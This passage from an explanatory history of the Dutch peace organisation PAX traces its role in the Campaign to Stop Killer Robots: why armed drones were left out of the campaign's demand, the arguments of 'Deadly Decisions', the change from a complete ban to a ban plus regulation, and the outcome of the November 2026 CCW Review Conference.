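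PAX claimed little credit at the time. In *Video first conference Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, it wrote only that it had been present and given input on the work plan along with the other campaigners, though it listed itself first among the leadership.

### Why the campaign left out armed drones

Several groups at the conference worked against armed drones, among them Drone Wars UK, Reprieve and the American group CODEPINK, which had already joined the campaign. But Wareham told the conference that the campaign would not extend its demand to armed drones. She promised to be careful with the wording and asked anyone uncomfortable with it to write in. Five days after the conference, more than 600 people marched to the air base at Waddington, from which Britain had just begun to direct drone strikes in Afghanistan, as Truthout's *How Europeans Are Opposing Drone and Robot Warfare* describes.

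The main reason was that a person still decides whether a drone fires. Goose called some uses of drones objectionable, including targeted killings, but the campaign objected to removing that person from the decision. Human Rights Watch later wrote that weapons short of full autonomy "raise different kinds of concerns". Struyk and Ekelhof also argued that rules on drones were already lagging behind events, but governments could still act before autonomous weapons existed.

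The campaign probably also had a tactical reason to leave out armed drones. Sharkey told the conference that 76 countries already had drone technology, so a ban on armed drones could have met resistance from many more governments. A narrow demand was also easier to agree on, and several founders had seen in the campaign against landmines how much a single demand helped a coalition.

Participants in the ethics workshop recognised a drawback to the decision. If the objection to autonomous weapons is that no human decides, weapons with a human in charge can start to look good. Asaro answered that the campaign was not calling drones ethical and that its members could oppose them on other grounds. But in October, Human Rights Watch came close to making remotely controlled weapons look good when it argued that they could provide many of the benefits people claimed for autonomous ones.

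Some experts thought the two issues could not be separated in practice. Marcel Dickow and Hilmar Linnenkamp, writing for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, argued that autonomous drones could be hard to disarm later, and that Germany should keep weapons off its drones altogether. Goose had similarly warned in London that states might add crude software to existing machines and rush them into use. This is a serious objection to waiting, but a ban on autonomous weapons would at least make that last step illegal.

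### PAX's separate position on drones

IKV Pax Christi took up the issue of drones on its own. Zwijnenburg was the contact for its position paper, *Armed & Dangerous* (2013). PAX summarises the position as "No, unless…", based on moral, legal, political and military objections.

PAX's *Policy brief Bewapende Drones* (2014) ("Policy brief on armed drones") spelled out the "unless" for Dutch members of parliament the following April. The government was planning to buy four unarmed Reapers, and PAX thought it very likely that it would arm them fairly soon. PAX opposed buying armed drones, or drones that could later carry weapons, unless the government met these conditions:

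- Parliament would have to consent before the government armed drones or bought armed ones.
- The forces using them would need conclusive information about each target, checked on the ground and not drawn only from intercepted signals.
- The drones would need a clear role within a wider mission, because their constant presence could leave civilians living in fear, as in Pakistan and Yemen.

PAX worried, as it had in 2011, that drones would make governments quicker to use force. If strikes caused fear and a desire for revenge, they would undermine the lasting peace they were supposed to serve. PAX also wanted the Dutch intelligence services to stop sharing information with the United States for as long as that information might be used in drone strikes in Somalia.

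These conditions mostly concern how people decide to use a drone, so they would make little sense for a weapon that chose its own targets. IKV Pax Christi had covered both kinds of weapon in a single 2011 report. By the end of 2013 it was seeking strict conditions for drones and, through the campaign, a complete ban on autonomous weapons.

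## PAX in the campaign from the first UN talks to November 2026

On 15 November 2013, less than seven months after the London launch, governments at the annual meeting of the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold their first talks on autonomous weapons. The CCW is the UN treaty framework in Geneva under which states had banned blinding lasers in 1995. Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador, proposed that experts meet informally for four days in May 2014. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state could have blocked the talks, but none objected.

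The decision committed states only to a discussion. Ekelhof, by then an intern in PAX's killer robots programme, still called it historic in an article for PAX, because it could lead to a ban. The ban might be a sixth protocol to the convention or a treaty negotiated outside the UN. PAX hoped that the CCW would soon adopt a mandate to negotiate. PAX has been involved in the Geneva talks since they began in 2014.

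### "Deadly Decisions"

*Deadly Decisions* (Ekelhof and Struyk, 2014), a PAX policy paper written before the May meeting, gave eight objections to fully autonomous weapons and repeated the campaign's demand for a complete, pre-emptive ban. Until a treaty existed, PAX wanted states to observe a moratorium that also covered research and testing.

Ekelhof and Struyk first object that killing without human judgement is wrong in itself. They cite the Martens Clause, a principle in the law of war under which "the dictates of the public conscience" apply where no treaty does. A survey by Charli Carpenter had found that most Americans opposed the weapons, with disapproval highest among respondents with a military background. Ekelhof and Struyk conclude that using a weapon that citizens reject so strongly should count as a violation of international law, but one survey in one country is weak support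 for that conclusion. They respond more convincingly to the claim that robots would behave well because they feel no anger or fear. A commander can still send a robot out of revenge, and feelings also hold soldiers back, as when Syrian soldiers deserted rather than kill civilians.

The second objection is that these weapons weaken democratic control over war. Voters turn against wars when soldiers come home dead or traumatised, or tell people what they saw. A government that sends machines avoids most of this, so parliament has less reason to question the decision to fight. The 2011 report had already warned that risk-free war might tempt governments, but it said less about who could stop them.

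Ekelhof and Struyk raise two more objections, both following *Losing Humanity*. They doubt that software could tell civilians from combatants or judge when harm to civilians is excessive. They quote Noel Sharkey as saying that vision systems could not tell a person from a statue or from a dog on its hind legs, though vision systems now can. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the roboticist Ronald Arkin thought machines might match humans at recognising civilians within 20 years.

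They point out that the law has no formula for excessive harm, such as a permitted number of dead children per low-level terrorist. Someone has to weigh each attack, and a small change, such as a soldier raising his hands, can alter the answer.

The fifth objection extends the argument about responsibility from 2011 by going through the candidates one by one:

- Punishing the robot would mean nothing to it or to the victims.
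- No single programmer knows the whole of a program with millions of lines of code.
- A manufacturer can warn buyers of the weapon's limits, which makes it hard to hold liable for what the weapon later does.
- The commander has not chosen the target and cannot predict what the software will choose.

The argument is weakest for the commander, because somebody still decides to launch the weapon, and a court could hold that person responsible for releasing something so unpredictable.

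The sixth objection is secrecy. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon is lawful, but they need not publish the result. Ekelhof and Struyk listed only five countries, including the Netherlands, with formal procedures for these checks. They also describe how American military lawyers approved the Predator drone for surveillance and, when the armed forces later fitted it with Hellfire missiles, said no new review was necessary because they had already approved both the drone and the missiles. Developers could build an autonomous weapon in the same way and avoid scrutiny until they armed it.

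The last two objections concern the weapons' longer-term effects. Ekelhof and Struyk expected the weapons to cause fear and hatred, and to provoke attacks on civilians in the countries that used them. They based this on evidence from drones. In Yemen, for example, Al-Qaida grew from 200 or 300 members to more than 1,000 after American strikes began in 2009, though that does not show that the strikes caused the growth. They also expected the weapons to spread because they would be cheap and easy to copy. Rival machines running secret algorithms would then fight each other, with results that nobody could predict.

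### Technology and the companies that make it

PAX's later research moved from the general case against autonomous weapons to the technology and its makers. PAX describes *Increasing complexity* as a study of three trends (artificial intelligence, automatic target recognition and swarming) and of how people can keep meaningful control over weapons that use them. *Don't be evil?* covers technology companies' role in developing autonomous weapons. PAX wants companies with relevant products to adopt policies that prevent them from contributing to such weapons, even unintentionally.

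This resembles PAX's earlier campaign against investment in the makers of cluster munitions. A company can change its policy without waiting for a consensus in Geneva. But a promise not to contribute to autonomous weapons is harder to keep and to check, because products such as image recognition software have civilian uses, unlike cluster bombs, and the companies that sell them may not know where they will end up.

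The coalition took a similar approach in 2025. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, the campaign and the investment firm Etica Funds launched a statement for investors to support a treaty.

### The Netherlands

In *Deadly Decisions*, PAX asked every government to develop a national policy and to start working out what "meaningful human control" means. The Netherlands still had neither in 2013. By 2026 a Dutch diplomat, In den Bosch, chaired the CCW's group of government experts on autonomous weapons, and the Dutch government publicly welcomed the idea of international rules.

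The Netherlands was more cautious about calling for negotiations. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 42 states, including Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft under discussion. The Netherlands was not part of this group, did not join when four more countries did in November, and did not sponsor that year's UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Its caution may be partly explained by In den Bosch's role as chair, since a country that chairs talks often avoids taking sides in them.

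A national campaign's effect may also show in parliament. Since 2023, the coalition has collected signatures from members of parliament pledging to press their governments for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 17 countries where 132 members in total had signed, including Belgium and Germany but not the Netherlands. The Netherlands is also not among the countries where 41 more members signed in 2025. PAX may have preferred to lobby Dutch members in other ways, as it did with its policy brief on armed drones.

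### From a complete ban to a ban and regulation

PAX now wants states to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and to regulate other autonomous weapons, so that people use them within legal and ethical limits. It no longer asks for a ban on everything it calls an autonomous weapon.

PAX does not explain the change on its website, but much of it probably comes from a wider definition. In 2014, Ekelhof and Struyk wrote only about "fully autonomous" weapons. They left out missile defences such as the American Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, even though they thought human oversight of these systems was minimal at best. PAX's definition now covers any weapon that uses sensor readings to detect a target and apply force to it, including the Goalkeeper gun. A complete ban on this larger group would remove defences that protect sailors from missiles, so PAX needed a second set of rules for weapons it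 was willing to accept.

PAX's demand on fully autonomous weapons has hardly changed, except that it no longer uses the word "pre-emptive". PAX points to the Kargu in Libya and to attack drones with growing autonomy in Ukraine, and a ban can no longer come before weapons like these.

The campaign moved in the same direction. Around 2019, Stop Killer Robots still said it aimed to "preemptively ban fully autonomous weapons". Its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) shows that by the spring of 2024 the campaign wanted a treaty that prohibited weapons that target people and weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and that set rules for the rest. The campaign's mission statement now refers to a treaty "to prohibit and regulate".

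The campaign's demand is therefore stricter than the summary on PAX's website, which does not mention a separate ban on weapons that target people. For example, the campaign would ban a sentry gun that fires at anyone who enters a small fenced area, even if an officer supervises it and can switch it off, because its targets are people. Under PAX's summary, states might only regulate the gun if the officer's control were good enough.

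In practice PAX supports the stricter version. In September 2025, Roos Boer of PAX delivered the campaign's statement on human control at the CCW, which PAX reproduces in *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025). States were discussing a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised after each round. Boer welcomed its limits on the types of target and on how long and over how large an area a weapon may operate. But she objected that the latest revision had removed a general prohibition on weapons without meaningful human control and tied control more closely to compliance with existing law. She said that only a specific ban on systems that target people would be ethically and legally viable.

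Her second objection matters because, under a narrower text that required human control only as a way to comply with the law of war, a state could drop that control once its machines complied with the law well enough.

Regulation also brings back a problem Human Rights Watch raised in 2013, when it preferred a ban because people would argue over every exception. A two-part treaty has to distinguish fully autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, and states would have a strong incentive to classify their own weapons as acceptable.

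In 2025 the campaign expanded its scope to include AI systems that suggest targets to human commanders, on the grounds that they were already contributing to serious harm to civilians. These systems do not count as autonomous weapons because a person still approves the attack. The campaign's demand for a treaty still covers only autonomous weapons.

### PAX on the steering committee

PAX is listed as a member of the steering committee in 2013 and 2014, and again in the annual reports for 2024 and 2025. It very likely kept its seat in between. Some outside lists instead name Pax Christi International, the Brussels federation, but the campaign's own lists for these years never do. They name IKV Pax Christi or PAX. The confusion probably comes from PAX's old name.

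Miriam Struyk sat on the committee for IKV Pax Christi in 2013. Daan Kayser now leads PAX's project on autonomous weapons, and Boer has spoken for the campaign at the UN, but these roles don't establish who holds PAX's seat on the committee today.

When Mary Wareham stepped down as coordinator in March 2021, the campaign had 172 member organisations in 62 countries. She handed the daily work to the campaign's own staff, and Human Rights Watch no longer supplied the coordinator. The campaign was still not a legal entity. Mines Action Canada acted as its legal and financial sponsor and managed its money and staff.

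Nicole van Rooijen, who had worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross for more than a decade, became executive director in January 2025 and has led the campaign from Geneva. A Swiss association set up for the campaign in 2023 was dormant until August 2025. The steering committee remained responsible for governance and strategy, including membership, grants to members and staff appointments.

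In its 2025 report the campaign lists nine organisations on the committee:

- Amnesty International
- Article 36
- the Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation, from Nigeria
- Human Rights Watch
- the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC)
- Mines Action Canada
- PAX
- Protection, a disarmament group based in Egypt and France
- Seguridad Humana en Latinoamérica y el Caribe, a regional network

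So five of the seven organisations that met in New York in 2012 were still on it. PAX is formally an ordinary member. In the 2024 report, Maria Pia Devoto signs as chair, and the vice-chair is Peter Asaro, one of ICRAC's founders.

PAX is on the member lists in both the annual reports and Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page. The page lists twelve members, including Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation, which are not in the annual reports' list. The annual reports are probably more reliable, since former members' names often stay on web pages.

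Committee membership shows little about what each organization did. In April 2024, for instance, the campaign held a civil society forum in Vienna called Action at the Crossroads, alongside an Austrian government conference that 144 states attended. The forum had 180 registered participants and 38 speakers, including Jody Williams. The campaign credits Soka Gakkai International and Mines Action Canada with helping to bring ten young delegates to the two events, but it does not describe PAX's contribution.

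### Does the landmine model fit?

Wareham recalls that, from the beginning, commentators called the campaign's goal futile and unrealistic. One reason for doubt is that its founders took their method from the campaign against landmines, a very different weapon. Landmines were old and simple, with hundreds of thousands of visible victims, and many armies could give them up without feeling much weaker. Autonomy is new, and the strongest armed forces expect to depend on it. Speakers at the London conference had already acknowledged this difficulty.

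An autonomous weapon is also harder for an inspector to recognise than a mine, because an autonomous drone and a piloted one may differ only in their software.

Wareham replied that the campaigners trusted their "tried and tested methodology", and that it had worked better than the critics expected. Government officials and serving officers told the campaigners they had been waiting for a campaign like this. By 2021, nearly 100 countries had recognised the importance of human control. This is good evidence that the method wins support, but not that it can persuade the few states that are building the weapons.

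Ekelhof and Struyk answered the military objection differently. They accepted that states which fear falling behind are reluctant to accept a ban, and that states with a new weapon usually want a treaty only once it would keep others from getting that weapon. They took this as a reason to act before anybody had the weapons. This was a reasonable argument in 2014, but it is much weaker now that armies are using them.

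Support for older weapons treaties has also weakened. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that European countries had recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. States that give up a ban on mines when they feel threatened may be slow to accept one on weapons they consider more useful.

But under the landmine model, states can also leave a forum where talks are blocked, as Norway did over cluster munitions. States had kept the talks on autonomous weapons in the CCW for twelve years and had not yet tried leaving.

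### The Review Conference of November 2026

The UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross committee had asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. In March, In den Bosch said that states would realistically miss this deadline. The expert group finished three years of work early on 5 September with a report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", though a record number of states now supported negotiations. The Dutch government saw the report as a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026).

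The next decision fell to the Review Conference, a meeting of the CCW's member states in Geneva that November. The campaign's one demand was a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, as it explained in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). PAX had asked for negotiations the year before. By the middle of the conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

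*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries weakened the text over several days. Most states began the week behind a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, alternatives had appeared for each important word, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present could explain, and during the night it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still referred to states negotiating prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and they were gone by half past three.

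On Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The states did not decide what the instrument would contain or whether it would be binding, and any of them can block its adoption.

Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026) ("Countries to work on rules for autonomous weapons") gave Dutch readers a more hopeful account, reporting that 128 countries had agreed to work on international rules for the next two years. This is accurate but incomplete. The CCW decides by consensus, so the number probably reflects how many states belong to the convention and is weak evidence of how many want a treaty.

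Van Rooijen responded for the coalition that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk" while armies were already using the technology. Løvold quotes nobody from PAX, but the result fell well short of what PAX had asked for and fits its existing complaint that a small minority of states uses the consensus rule to obstruct the CCW.

Løvold concluded that states that want rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Paul Hannon, presumably the Mines Action Canada campaigner, agreed, commenting under the article that the CCW had achieved nothing of substance since 1995. PAX had already pointed to the UN General Assembly as another forum. States vote there, and on 29 October 2026 one of its committees had adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons with the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*. Russia and the United States could not veto a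 treaty negotiated outside the CCW. The treaty would bind them only if they joined, but other states could still use it to set a standard, as they did with landmines.
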